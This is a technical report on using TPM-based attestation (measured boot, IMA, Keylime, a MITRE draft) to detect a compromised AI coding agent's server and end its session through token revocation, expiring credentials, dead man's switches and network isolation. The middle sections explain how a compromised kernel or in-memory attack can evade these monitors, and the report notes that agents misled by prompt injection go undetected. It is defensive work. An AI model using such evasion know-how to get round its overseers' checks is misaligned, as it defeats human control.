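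A signature shows who approved a driver and that nobody has changed it since, but the driver may still contain mistakes. In *Unveiling BYOVD threats*, Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026) examined 8,779 malware samples that load 773 different signed drivers, and found seven previously unknown vulnerable drivers. Once an attacker is inside the kernel, the rules that protected the antivirus service from administrators no longer apply.

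Patching has a similar limit, because it fixes only the flaws that somebody has found. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the most frequently exploited flaws were zero-days, which attackers were using before a fix existed. Those flaws were in business applications rather than kernels, but a kernel can have undiscovered flaws too. Anderson argued that if one of the Air Force's test teams failed to break into a system, the system's security would still be unknown, though no team was known to have failed at the time.

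Hardening therefore makes a kernel compromise less likely but does not change what the attacker can do after one. The company must also confirm that the hardening is in place. An administrator can query the coding agent's server to check whether lockdown is on and which drivers are loaded, but the results come from the kernel, which can falsify them if it is compromised.

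## How integrity is measured and judged

If the kernel on the coding agent's server can report false information, the company needs evidence from another source. The TPM's startup record provides some, because earlier software measures the kernel before starting it. Evidence about what happens after startup is weaker because it comes mostly from the kernel itself.

### From power-on to the agent's files

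When the server powers on, its firmware runs first. It hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), adds an entry to a boot log and records the entry's hash in the TPM. The firmware then starts the bootloader, which does the same for the kernel before starting it. This process is called measured boot. An altered kernel cannot prevent its own measurement, because it runs only after its hash is in the TPM.

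*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 guide to attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, notes that the TPM does not collect measurements itself and depends on another component to supply them. *Attestation Security*, from the manual for the open-source attestation system Keylime, adds that nothing in the chip ensures that the log describes what really happened. The company therefore has to trust the firmware and the bootloader. In Keylime's example, a separate management controller on the server's circuit board loads the firmware and checks that it is authentic, so trust starts with that controller and the TPM.

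Secure Boot, a related feature, checks a signature on each boot stage and refuses to run any stage that fails. Attackers have got past it by installing an old bootloader with a known flaw but a valid signature. Vendors cannot easily revoke the old signing keys, because many machines would then fail to start. Measured boot records the exact bootloader in its log but doesn't block anything itself. A verifier can use that log to reject an outdated bootloader.

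After startup, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record. When a program first opens or runs a file covered by the operator's rules, IMA hashes the contents, adds the hash to a second log and records it in the TPM. According to Linux IMA's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the first entry in this log is a hash of the TPM registers that hold the boot measurements. That entry links the log to a particular startup.

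IMA can also enforce rules locally, in a mode called appraisal. The kernel refuses access to a file whose hash or signature is wrong, and it needs no TPM or verifier to do so. Appraisal is quick, and useful as long as the kernel is uncompromised, but it would accept an old version of a program that has a known flaw and a valid signature. A verifier with an up-to-date list of approved versions could reject that version.

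A typical boot log has about 50 entries, according to Linux IMA's *IMA Event Log*. Reasonable IMA rules produce about 5,000 entries during startup, and the IMA log can grow to 100,000 over time.

### How the TPM protects a log

Both logs are ordinary data, so an attacker could edit them. The TPM makes the edits detectable with a small set of registers that software cannot set to a chosen value. Apart from restarting the machine, which resets the registers, the only way to change one is to extend it:

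new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them.

In this simplified example, every value has two digits, and H joins the two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The table shows a three-entry IMA log from the coding agent's server, first with the approved agent program and then with an altered one.

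| Log entry | Approved measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with altered agent program | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Boot registers | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Agent program | 27 | 53 | 72 | 01 |
| Test runner | 63 | 28 | 63 | 66 |

In the approved case, the second step joins 41 and 27 into 4127, which leaves a remainder of 53. The third step joins 53 and 63 into 5363, which leaves 28. Changing the second measurement from 27 to 72 changes the final value from 28 to 66, even though the test runner is the same in both cases.

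An attacker could edit the log to show 27 again. Anyone who repeated the calculation from the edited log would get 28, but the TPM would still hold 66. The order of entries matters too, since swapping the first two approved measurements would give 41.

This toy function is too weak for real use because the attacker could bring the register from 66 back to 28 by adding a fourth entry of 24. With SHA-256, there is no known practical way to find such an entry.

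### One check, from nonce to verdict

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work of attestation into roles. The table applies their main ones to the coding agent.

| Role | Task | In the coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The agent's server, including its TPM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware behind the evidence | The TPM's manufacturer, through a certificate |
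| Reference value provider | Supplies approved measurements | The operating system's vendor and the company's own software team |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a policy | A Keylime server on another machine |
| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The repository server and the database |

Before the first check, the company registers the server. The server's TPM has a permanent key, certified by the manufacturer, and a separate key for signing evidence. A Keylime service called the registrar confirms that both keys belong to the same TPM. The certificate shows that the TPM is genuine but not which server contains it, so the company has to record that itself. Without a reliable record, according to Keylime, an attacker could get the verifier to apply the wrong policy to a server.

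Keylime's default is for the verifier to contact each server. In a newer, experimental mode, which Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes, the server makes contact instead, and a check runs as follows:

1. A small Keylime program on the server tells the verifier what kinds of evidence it can provide. Keylime calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.
2. The verifier replies with a nonce (a random number for use only once), a choice of TPM registers and a deadline.
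3. The program passes the nonce to the TPM, which returns a quote. This is a signed statement that covers the nonce and the contents of the chosen registers.
4. The program sends the quote and the logs to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the quote contains the right nonce.
6. The verifier replays the logs, repeating the extend calculation for every entry, and confirms that the result matches the quote.
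7. The verifier compares the entries with its reference values and marks the check as a pass or a fail.

Keylime reports a failure as a broken evidence chain if the evidence itself is unreliable, or as a policy violation if the evidence is consistent but describes an unapproved state.

Suppose the altered agent program is running and the TPM register holds 66. If the attacker sends the true log, it matches the quote but shows 72, which is not an approved measurement. If the attacker edits the log to show 27, the replay gives 28, which does not match the quote. If the attacker sends an old quote from when the register held 28, that quote contains the wrong nonce. All three attempts fail. The program that sends the evidence runs on the attacker's machine, but the verifier does not have to trust it because it only carries the evidence.

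The server may open files while the check runs, which complicates the replay. IMA adds each entry to its log just before it extends the TPM register, so the log may contain a few entries that the quote does not cover. Linux IMA advises the verifier to replay entries until the result matches the quote and leave the rest for the next check. That check can start from the last verified entry, which avoids replaying up to 100,000 entries each time.

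Comparing the final registers with fixed reference values, without using the logs, works poorly on most servers. According to Keylime, an update to the firmware, bootloader or kernel changes the boot registers. The IMA register is even less predictable, since programs may open the same approved files in a different order after each restart. Keylime therefore lets the company write rules for the boot log and check each file in the IMA log against a list of approved hashes or a signature.

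A nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier asked for it. RFC 9334 also permits timestamps from synchronised clocks, or epoch identifiers, which are values that a trusted service sends out at intervals to be included in new evidence. None of these methods shows that the measurements themselves are recent. If IMA hashed the agent program on Monday, a quote signed on Friday would still be fresh. Keylime therefore warns that the IMA log does not guarantee a file's current state.

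The result must then reach the repository server. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes, which they compare to a passport and a background check. In the passport model, the verifier gives a signed result to the agent's server, which presents it whenever it requests access. In the background-check model, the repository server receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back directly. A passport is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the agent's server after the verifier has issued one can keep using it until it expires.

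The relying party applies its own policy to the result. The repository server might refuse all access after a failure, while a less sensitive service might only limit access. A false failure can therefore also do damage. Keylime's definition of a successful attack includes making a healthy machine fail the integrity check, because an attacker could use false failures to disrupt systems that rely on the results.

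If the coding agent's server is a virtual machine in a public cloud, its TPM is probably virtual too. A virtual TPM is software that the cloud provider runs, often as part of the hypervisor. Keylime points out that no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs, so the company usually has to rely on the provider's assurance that one works correctly. A virtual TPM does the same calculations and exchanges the same messages as a physical one, but a compromised hypervisor could falsify its registers.

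### MITRE's rules for combining evidence

A server can produce evidence about its hardware, software and behaviour, and one kind may look bad while the others look fine. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for combining this evidence into a single verdict. The researchers work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and at two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Their draft, published for comment in May 2026, covers software that runs inside TEEs, but much of it would also suit an ordinary server with a TPM.

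The common practice of checking a machine only when it starts would not detect an attacker who later loads unapproved code or compromises the kernel. The draft therefore divides evidence into three layers and collects the third at regular intervals while the software runs.

| Layer | What it establishes | Examples of evidence | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The hardware is genuine and its firmware is approved | A signed hardware report, boot measurements, a minimum firmware version, confirmation that debugging is off | PASS or FAIL |
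| Image | The software is what the operator intended | Hashes and signatures of software packages, IMA entries from startup, a signed list of components | PASS or FAIL |
| Runtime | The kernel is unmodified and programs behave as expected | Hashes of important kernel tables, a list of loaded kernel modules, program launches, outgoing connections | PASS, ALERT or FAIL |

A single FAIL makes the overall verdict FAIL, and the relying party withdraws access immediately. An ALERT with no FAIL makes the overall verdict ALERT, so the software keeps its access and the relying party receives a warning. Otherwise the verdict is PASS. A server with several graphics processors needs a separate report from each, and one failure fails the whole machine.

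Suppose the coding agent's server passes the platform and image checks, but a script the agent started connects to an unfamiliar address. The result depends on the company's runtime policy. ALERT lets a company observe normal behaviour and refine its rules before enforcing them. If the company never starts enforcing them, unusual behaviour will never end a session. OpenShell's logging mode carries the same risk.

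A company can also leave out whole layers. The smallest of the draft's three profiles checks only the platform, the next adds the image, and the full profile adds runtime evidence. Inactive layers do not affect the verdict, so a server on the smallest profile can receive a PASS no matter what software it is running. Spina and colleagues require each deployment to publish which layers are active. The repository server would have to read that information along with the verdict.

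The draft also limits who can approve software. An insider with permission to deploy software could install an altered kernel and add its hash to the approved list. To prevent this, the platform's vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the customer cannot override them. The customer sets the values for its own applications. This stops a dishonest administrator from approving an altered kernel, but it leaves the customer dependent on the vendor's list.

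A Keylime server sends its logs to another machine for comparison, whereas Spina and colleagues put the comparison inside the TEE or right next to it, and only the signed verdict leaves. This keeps the contents of memory private and avoids sending gigabytes of data at every check. However, the verifier shares a machine with the software it judges, so the verdict depends on the TEE's protection. A verifier with altered settings could also sign a false PASS, so the draft recommends hashing those settings and including the hash in the image evidence.

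### Models, prompts, data sources and scripts

Spina and colleagues fit AI systems into the same layers, with special treatment for several components.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can fill more than 100 gigabytes, and hashing them all at startup would take too long. The draft proposes storing them with authenticated encryption, so that decryption fails if anyone has changed the file. A key service releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. Since the machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, the integrity check adds little delay. A publisher's signature on the weights and their accompanying files shows where the model came from. If the coding agent's model runs in an AI company's data centre, these checks would have to happen there, and the agent's own server could not provide any evidence about the weights.

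Guardrail files contain the system prompt, content filters and safety rules. IMA can hash these files as the software loads them. The draft recommends keeping such rules in separate files, because a rule written into the application's code is covered only by the hash of the entire software package. A mismatch in that hash would show that something had changed, but not whether it was a safety rule.

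Many agents look up documents or database records while they work. Under the draft, the operator signs a list of approved sources, which may include hashes of document collections, and a monitor in the kernel compares outgoing connections with the list. This would catch a coding agent that began reading instructions from an unknown website. Hostile instructions inside an approved source would still get through, and the company's own bug tracker would almost certainly be on the coding agent's list.

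Interpreted code is harder to measure. A general program called an interpreter reads a Python script and carries out its instructions, and the script may fetch or generate more code as it runs. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that IMA may miss such code and recommend monitoring behaviour as well.

The coding agent poses a further difficulty because its job is to write and run new code. Even if IMA hashes every new script, no reference value can exist for a file the agent has just written. Enforcing a strict list of approved files would end the session whenever the agent tested its work. The company could exclude the agent's working folder from the IMA rules, but a misled agent would probably put harmful scripts there. It might be better to run new code in a separate virtual machine without credentials and apply strict file checks only to the server that holds the credentials.

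The draft allows outside tools to report that a model's outputs have drifted from their usual pattern, but it leaves the contents of those reports to future work. It also defers requirements for agents that attest to one another.

### Four cases on an emulated TPM

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Anton Sokolov also treated a model as one of the measured components. He ran an emulated TPM on a single workstation and simulated a measured boot with four registers, one of which held a stand-in for the model's hash. He also created a record of an agent's action. When he requested a quote, he combined the nonce with a hash of the action's outcome and had the emulated TPM sign both, which tied the outcome to the state of the registers.

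| Case | What the verifier received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | A new quote with the expected registers | Attested |
| Changed model measurement | A new, validly signed quote in which the model's register was different | Contested |
| Replayed quote | The quote from the good state, in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | The quote from the good state, with a different outcome | Rejected |

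The changed model measurement is the most relevant case for a kill switch, because the agent's own action record could still look normal. Only the register shows that the model is not the approved one.

These results show that the protocol can work, but not that it can withstand an attack. An emulated TPM is an ordinary program, so an attacker who controls the workstation's operating system could change its registers or take its signing key. The verifier was a simplified stand-in that did not check manufacturers' certificates. The model's "hash" was an arbitrary value rather than a measurement of real weights, and the action record was artificial. Sokolov tested only one example of each verdict, so the Expired case, for instance, covered an old nonce but not an expired certificate. He proposes a test with real hardware, a complete verifier and a measured model as the next step.

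Even with real hardware, an investigator might not be able to confirm a recorded outcome by repeating the run. This limit is specific to AI. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model might give a different answer to the same input. The quote can still link the recorded outcome to a measured machine.

### Compromises that leave the evidence intact

IMA hashes a file when a program first opens it. If an attacker later changes the agent program's code in memory, the file on disk stays the same and IMA records nothing new. Later quotes will still match the log, which will contain only approved entries. IMA does detect when one program opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, and it adds a special log entry to warn that the recorded hash may be unreliable.

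MITRE's runtime layer can detect some in-memory attacks by their effects, such as an unexpected program launch. But Spina and colleagues exclude attacks that alter only data. For example, if an attacker changes the value that marks a user as an administrator, the program's code stays the same and its behaviour may look normal.

An attacker who compromises the kernel after startup creates a larger gap. The boot measurements remain correct because the server started with the approved kernel, but the compromised kernel can then leave files out of the IMA log or record an approved hash for an altered file. The TPM signs whatever it has received, so the quote is genuine and matches the log. Keylime's stated security model allows for an attacker who controls the network and almost everything on the server, but it assumes that the components that take the measurements, which for IMA include the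 kernel, are sound.

Such an attacker may still leave evidence. If they ran an unapproved program to attack the kernel, IMA may have recorded it while the kernel was still sound, and they cannot remove that entry from the TPM's register. To avoid leaving a trace, they would have to attack the kernel without using any unapproved file that the IMA rules cover, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in an approved program that is already running.

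Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, worked out mathematically what an attacker has to do to avoid detection. In his example, a company scans computers for viruses before letting them join its network. The scanner depends on the kernel, and a separate component checks the kernel. If the scan runs before the kernel check, an attacker who corrupted the kernel months ago can use it to hide a virus from the scanner, then restore the kernel before it is checked. If the kernel check runs first, the attacker must instead corrupt the kernel or the scanner in the short time before the scan, or have already corrupted one of the components that check them.

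Rowe proved a general version of this result. If a system measures its deeper components first and every measurement looks good, any undetected compromise must involve either a recent attack on a component that has already passed its check or an attack on something deeper. The proof assumes that a sound measuring component always detects a compromise in its target. Real measurements are less reliable, so Rowe's result is a best case.

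The result explains why IMA's evidence weakens with time. The bootloader measures the kernel once, but the kernel then measures files for as long as the server runs. A "recent" attack on the kernel can therefore have happened at any time since startup, possibly months ago. Checking the kernel repeatedly, as MITRE's runtime layer does, shortens that period.

Those repeated checks help most when they run outside the kernel. The draft allows several methods, including eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel, so a compromised kernel could mislead them. The basic checks would also miss code that an attacker attaches through the kernel's tracing features, because that code would not change the tables they hash. Spina and colleagues say that thorough implementations should list such attachments and that others must disclose the gap.

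Another weakness is that a TPM register does not identify the software that extended it. Keylime considers this a minor problem for IMA, where the verifier looks for unapproved files, because an attacker can add entries to the log but cannot remove one that shows such a file. Rowe shows that it can matter more when several components share a register. If the verifier is waiting for confirmation that a kernel check succeeded, a compromised virus scanner could add a good result for a check that never took place. Rowe proposes giving each measuring component a register that only it can extend. Ordinary TPMs can distinguish only five groups of components, so he suggests that virtual TPMs may eventually suit this better.

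None of these improvements would detect that a coding agent had obeyed a hostile instruction in a bug report, and Spina and colleagues say that infrastructure attestation cannot cover prompt injection. Their runtime layer might detect the agent contacting an unfamiliar address, but if the agent pushed stolen data to its usual repository, the verdict would remain PASS.

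## How a failed check ends the session

If Keylime's verifier finds an altered agent program in the log from the coding agent's server, the agent keeps its credentials, its open database connection and its two sub-agents until something acts on that finding. The table lists six ways to stop the agent. Each leaves part of the session running, so the company will need several.

| Actuator | What it stops | What can continue |
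|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The agent program, if the kernel obeys | Sub-agents on other machines, copied credentials, queued work |
| Cancelling the job in a scheduler | Automatic restarts and new runs | Processes on a server that ignores the order |
| Revoking tokens | New requests to services that check for revocation | Open connections, and requests to services that don't check |
| Refusing to renew credentials | Requests made after the credential expires | Requests made before then |
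| Withholding decryption keys | Access to data the server has not yet unlocked | Access to data whose key is already in memory |
| Cutting network connections | The server's traffic with other machines | Local processes, and credentials copied elsewhere |

### Processes and scheduled jobs

If the server's kernel is sound, it can end the agent's process quickly. Linux can put the agent and every program it launches into one group and kill the whole group at once, including commands left running in the background. That would be enough to clear the server if the attacker altered only the agent program. But the failed check doesn't show how far the attacker got, so the company shouldn't rely on the kernel's report that the processes have gone.

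If the agent runs as a job under a scheduler, killing its process may not be enough. Many schedulers restart a job that ends unexpectedly, which might bring the agent back a few seconds later. Cancelling the job prevents the restart. But to kill the running processes, a scheduler usually relies on a helper program on each machine, and the helper depends on that machine's kernel. If the machine fails to kill them, the scheduler can still stop sending it new work.

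### Revoking tokens

Revoking a token takes effect at the service that receives it, which an attacker on the agent's server does not control. How soon it takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. A repository server that looks up every token in its own records can refuse the next request. Other services accept any token with a valid signature until it expires, without checking with the issuer whether it is still valid. CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)* calls this the token-lifetime problem.

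The problem can also arise when several organisations issue tokens in turn. Cross App Access is a proposed standard for connecting agents to business applications. According to WorkOS, a company's identity provider, the service that manages its accounts and logins, gives the agent a grant. Each application then exchanges that grant for its own access token. Blocking the agent at the identity provider would prevent new grants, but each application would still have to revoke any token it had already issued.

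Push revocation sends services a message when something changes. When Keylime's verifier finds a machine that violates its policy, it creates a signed notice containing the machine's identifier and the serial number of its certificate. Other machines verify the signature and run scripts the company has prepared. Keylime (2026) stresses that these scripts are for the other machines, because the failed one may ignore the notice.

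Keylime's manual illustrates the point with a server that uses a key to log in to a second server. A script that deletes the key from the first server works only if that server runs it correctly, and an attacker may have copied the key anyway. A better response is for the second server to remove the first from its list of permitted logins.

By default, Keylime sends notices only to machines that run its software, and the coding agent's repository server probably doesn't. Keylime can also send them to a web address the company chooses, an option called a webhook. A Keylime patch published by AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, describes the webhook as a way to notify other systems. The company has to set the address and run a service there that can look up which tokens belong to the failed server. Otherwise the repository server can keep accepting pushes from the altered program even after Keylime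 detects it.

### A common format for revocation messages

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) gives companies a standard format for these messages, so they don't need a separate arrangement with every service. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that a transmitter, such as an identity provider, sends to a receiver, such as a repository server. The events can concern "human or robotic users", so the standard does not exclude agents.

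Two kinds of event suit a failed integrity check. A device-compliance-change event reports that a machine is no longer compliant, and the receiver decides how to respond. A session-revoked event reports that a session has ended. In one of the specification's examples, a session-revoked event identifies sessions by user, device and organisation, and gives the reason as "This device is no longer compliant." An event like this could cover every session the coding agent has open from the server that failed the check.

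However, a product can support the standard without supporting that example. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out the minimum that products must implement to work together. The July draft covers session revocation, credential changes and device compliance, but a product needs to support only one of the three, so a repository server could meet its requirements and still ignore session-revoked events.

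The draft also requires products to recognise only two ways of naming the subject of these events: an email address, or an account identifier together with the name of the identity provider that issued it. If the coding agent works under a developer's account, an event that names the account might also log out the developer and any other agents using it. The company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account, or ideally a separate one for each session.

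Current products mostly support sending CAEP events. According to WorkOS, Okta sends them, Jamf uses them to report the condition of devices, and the open-source identity provider Keycloak added a transmitter in May 2026. But for the session to end, the service the agent is using has to receive the event and act on it. Google Workspace's *Available in closed beta* (2025) announced a receiver, with session revocation as the example. Microsoft has its own version of continuous access evaluation in its Entra ID identity service.

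It is unclear whether any of these products ends an AI agent's session when it receives such an event. The company could test this by revoking a trial agent's access and checking whether the repository server and the database refuse its next request. Okta's Agent SSO, generally available since August 24, gives agents their own identity when they connect to an application (Okta, 2026). An event could then name the agent rather than a person, but the application would still have to act on it.

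### Credentials that expire unless renewed

Push revocation, which cuts off access by sending a message, fails if the message gets lost or the receiver ignores it. With short-lived credentials, the agent loses access unless the company keeps renewing them.

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs their own identities, and SPIRE is software that issues the credentials. Spina and colleagues describe making credential renewal depend on the latest integrity verdict. After a PASS, SPIRE can issue or renew the credential. After an ALERT, renewal depends on the company's policy, which might allow it with closer monitoring. After a FAIL, SPIRE issues nothing new, and the company either revokes the existing credential or lets it expire. Spina and colleagues recommend a credential lifetime of no more than two to three times the interval between checks, or two to three minutes at their default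 interval of 60 seconds.

SPIRE does not do this by itself, so the company has to connect the verdict to it. SPIRE's built-in checks examine details such as where a scheduler placed a program, and Spina and colleagues do not accept those checks as a substitute for hardware-based evidence.

SPIFFE credentials are also most useful between an organisation's own services, because an outside repository host may accept only tokens it issued. A gateway on a separate machine can hold the repository token and forward the agent's requests only while the agent has a current SPIFFE credential. OpenShell's supervisor also keeps the real token from the agent, but it may run on the same host as the agent. An attacker who controls the kernel on the agent's host can misuse a separate gateway until the credential expires but can't copy the token.

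An open database connection may keep working for hours after the agent's credential expires. The database therefore has to close the connection when the credential expires, or require the agent to log in again at short intervals.

### Checking before a session and during it

Some products check a machine before giving an agent credentials, which is useful but does not by itself end a session already under way. Keycard and Smallstep (2026), two identity companies, announced a joint product for coding agents on March 23. Smallstep uses the machine's security chip to verify that the device is known and approved, then issues a short-lived certificate. The companies say a machine that fails this check gets no certificate and no access. Keycard controls which tools the agent can use and issues narrow credentials for each task.

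This would stop someone from starting the coding agent on an unapproved machine. The design also makes stolen credentials less useful. Livingstone explains in *Bringing Verified Device Identity to Agents with Smallstep* that the agent signs each request with a key that never leaves the machine's security chip. If an attacker copies the agent's token to another computer, a service that requires this signature will reject it. This protection is a valuable addition because none of the six actuators in the table can stop an attacker from copying the token.

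But the signature shows only that the request came from the same machine. If an attacker takes over the machine's kernel after the session starts, they can probably get the chip to sign their own requests. Keycard evaluates every tool call, and Smallstep lists revoking tokens and expiring certificates among the product's uses, but neither company described in its announcement a later failed integrity check triggering those steps automatically. A company that wanted this would have to repeat the check during the session and make revocation or renewal depend on the result. The product was only in early access when the companies announced it.

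### The dead man's switch

If an attacker blocks the server's evidence, the other services can fail closed only if they detect that it has stopped arriving. A dead man's switch, named after controls that stop a train if the driver lets go, treats missing evidence as a failed check.

In the design by Spina and colleagues, a publisher signs the verdicts and sends them to the relying parties. If the agent's server stops supplying evidence, the publisher waits for a set period, ideally twice the normal interval between reports, and then issues a FAIL. Because the publisher could also break down, or an attacker could block its messages, each relying party keeps its own time limit and treats the server as untrusted if no signed update arrives within that limit. The repository server would then refuse the agent's token even without receiving a FAIL.

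An attacker might try to hide missing PASS messages by resending an old one. To prevent this, every message has a timestamp, a signature and a number higher than the previous message's, and the relying party rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last it received. After a restart, the numbering starts over, and the relying party must discard its earlier trust in the server and wait for a complete new check.

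Keylime has a simpler timeout in its experimental mode, where the server contacts the verifier. If no new evidence arrives within five times the configured interval, the verifier stops accepting evidence from that server until the server registers again or an administrator reactivates it. The company would still need to make sure the repository server then withdraws the agent's access.

A dead man's switch works only against an attacker who blocks the evidence, not one who compromises the kernel after startup and keeps sending evidence that passes. It also ends healthy sessions when the network or the verifier fails.

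### Decryption keys

Spina and colleagues propose a key service for model weights that can also protect other data the agent needs. They recommend revoking the keys after a FAIL and say this makes the software "effectively" inert.

Keylime splits a key into two parts, and the server needs both to decrypt the data. The company's management tool sends one part, and the verifier sends the other only after the server passes the check.

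On many systems, revoking a key does not make the software inert. When a server unlocks an encrypted disk, it normally holds the key in memory so that it can keep reading and writing. That copy still works after the key service marks the key as revoked. An attacker who controls the kernel can also copy the key and use it to decrypt any files they have already taken.

Withholding the key has more effect once the server needs to request it again. If the coding agent's server restarts, it loses the key from memory and cannot unlock the disk without passing a new check. The company can also make the server request keys more often. For example, it could encrypt each customer's records under a different key and release that key only when the agent needs those records. A failed check would then protect the records the agent had not yet opened, but those it had already opened would remain exposed.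 The agent would also work more slowly because it would have to contact the key service each time.

### Network connections and the 2019 cloud study

Cutting a server off the network blocks the agent, any attacker working through it and any data still being sent out. The other end of each connection can cut it off without relying on the server.

Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), before AI agents were in common use. They built Bolted, a system for renting whole physical servers to customers who do not fully trust the cloud provider. Each customer's servers encrypted their traffic to one another with IPsec, a standard for protecting network connections. Keylime checked the servers and supplied their encryption keys.

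To imitate an attack, the researchers ran a script not on the approved list. IMA recorded it, and Keylime detected the violation in under a second. Keylime then sent a notice revoking the server's IPsec key, and the server lost its encrypted connections to the others. The whole process took about three seconds. This Bolted figure includes the time taken to cut off access, while Li and colleagues measured only the time to detection when they tested AEGIS.

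The result shows that a failed integrity check could isolate a server within seconds, even with 2019 technology. But it was an easy case because the kernel was sound, so IMA recorded the script correctly. The servers had no physical TPMs, and the researchers used an emulated one with delays based on measurements from a real chip. The response affected only connections within one customer's group of servers, so it would not have revoked a repository token at an outside company.

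Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues also listed two stronger responses. The customer could have the provider's network switches remove the server from its private network, which would work even if the server's kernel was compromised. The customer could also restart the server into a known good state and erase its memory, which would remove keys and any malicious code stored only in memory.

Isolating a server can prevent the company from collecting evidence over the network, and software on the server can still damage local files. If other people depend on a service the server runs, they lose access to it.

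### Sub-agents and delegated tokens

The coding agent's two sub-agents may be on other machines. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass credentials to one another along chains whose links are rarely verified cryptographically. If nobody recorded which agent supplied a token, the company may not know which tokens to revoke.

Suppose the sub-agent that runs the tests is on a healthy machine but has been taking instructions from a parent agent whose software an attacker altered. The sub-agent passes every integrity check, so an automatic system that considers only the sub-agent's machine will keep renewing its credentials. The sub-agent's access should therefore depend on the parent session's integrity checks as well as its own.

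A system can give each agent session an identifier and include it in every token the agent passes on. After a FAIL, each service can refuse all tokens with that identifier. A sub-agent that also works for another team can continue that work, because its tokens for that team have a different identifier.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe just-in-time access, in which an agent receives permission for a single task and loses it when the task ends. This leaves fewer tokens to find after a failure. If the sub-agent that updates libraries can publish a package only during an approved update, it will usually have no publishing token for an attacker to use.

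### Requests already sent

A queued build can still run after the company revokes the repository token, because the build server may use its own credentials. The company can prevent this by having the build server recheck the session's status just before starting the build, much like the block at the receiving service in Zhu and Wang's tests.

For the coding agent, a complete stop might go as follows:

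1. The verifier marks the server as failed and notifies the company's access service on another machine.
2. The access service tells the repository server and the database to refuse every token from the session, including those the sub-agents hold.
3. The database closes the session's open connections.
4. The build server cancels the session's queued builds and scheduled jobs.
5. A network switch isolates the agent's server.
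6. The scheduler cancels the agent's job so that it does not restart.

The access service should send these orders at the same time if it can. If it has to send them in sequence, it makes sense to start with the credentials, because an attacker may have copied them to a machine that the company can't isolate. The kernel on the agent's server does not control any of these steps, although it may not carry out the last one, which is to end the agent's processes.

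### Half-finished changes and safe states

Suppose the coding agent was changing how the web application stores addresses when the check failed. It had put the application into maintenance mode and converted half the customer records to the new format, but had not yet installed the matching code. Ending the session leaves the application offline, and turning maintenance mode off would cause errors for customers because the old code can't read the converted records.

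A kill switch therefore needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without the agent and without causing further harm. For this application, the safe state might be the last tested version of the code running with a complete set of records in the old format. The safe state depends on the agent's job. If an agent controls a building's cooling, for example, the kill switch may reach a safe state by handing control to a simple thermostat rather than switching the cooling off.

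Some systems can return to a safe state by themselves. A database, for example, lets a program group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the agent converts all the records in one transaction and loses its connection halfway, the database discards the partial work. The company could also have the agent push code only to a separate branch, so that an unfinished change never reaches the live application.

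When a change has already taken effect, the company may need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as converting the records back, restoring a file from a backup or refunding a payment. Many actions have no full remedy. For example, the company can't recall an email that someone has read or retrieve data that an attacker has copied. Keycard's chief executive, Ian Livingstone, told TechSpective, "The web actually doesn't have an undo button". He said many security chiefs start by forbidding agents to delete anything, and require a person's involvement when an agent makes a change that affects live systems.

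A separate service on a healthy machine should carry out the compensating actions, using its own credentials. The failed session should not do this itself, because an attacker may control its software and its credentials would have to stay active during the cleanup. The service needs a record of what the agent changed. That record has to come from the repository server, the database and other services, since an attacker could have edited the agent's own log. Even with this record, a person may have to decide which changes to keep. The altered program may have made some of the recent pushes, but reversing all of them could also remove legitimate fixes.

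Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine rather than repairing it while it runs. The replacement must pass all checks before it receives any access, and it cannot inherit permissions from the old machine. For the coding agent, this means a new server, new tokens and a new session. The company should also review the agent's saved notes and working files before copying them to the new server, since the attacker may have left instructions in them that even an uncompromised agent would follow.

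## Delays and false alarms

After a check fails, the altered program on the coding agent's server can keep pushing code and reading the database until the company's services act on the failure. The exposure window is the time between a compromise and the moment the agent can no longer act. A company can shorten this window by checking more often or by ending sessions on weaker evidence, but both raise the chance of ending a healthy session by mistake.

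### The length of the exposure window

Suppose checks run every T seconds and a compromise happens at a random moment. The wait for the next check is then anywhere from zero to T seconds, or T/2 on average. The verifier takes v seconds to obtain and judge the evidence, and the services take p seconds to withdraw access. For a compromise that lasts, and that the check can detect:

average exposure window = T/2 + v + p

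longest exposure window = T + v + p

If the company checks the server every 60 seconds, and verification takes one second and revocation takes two, the average delay is 30 + 1 + 2 = 33 seconds and the longest is 63 seconds. These verification and revocation times are realistic, since the 2019 Bolted test cut off a server's network connections in about three seconds.

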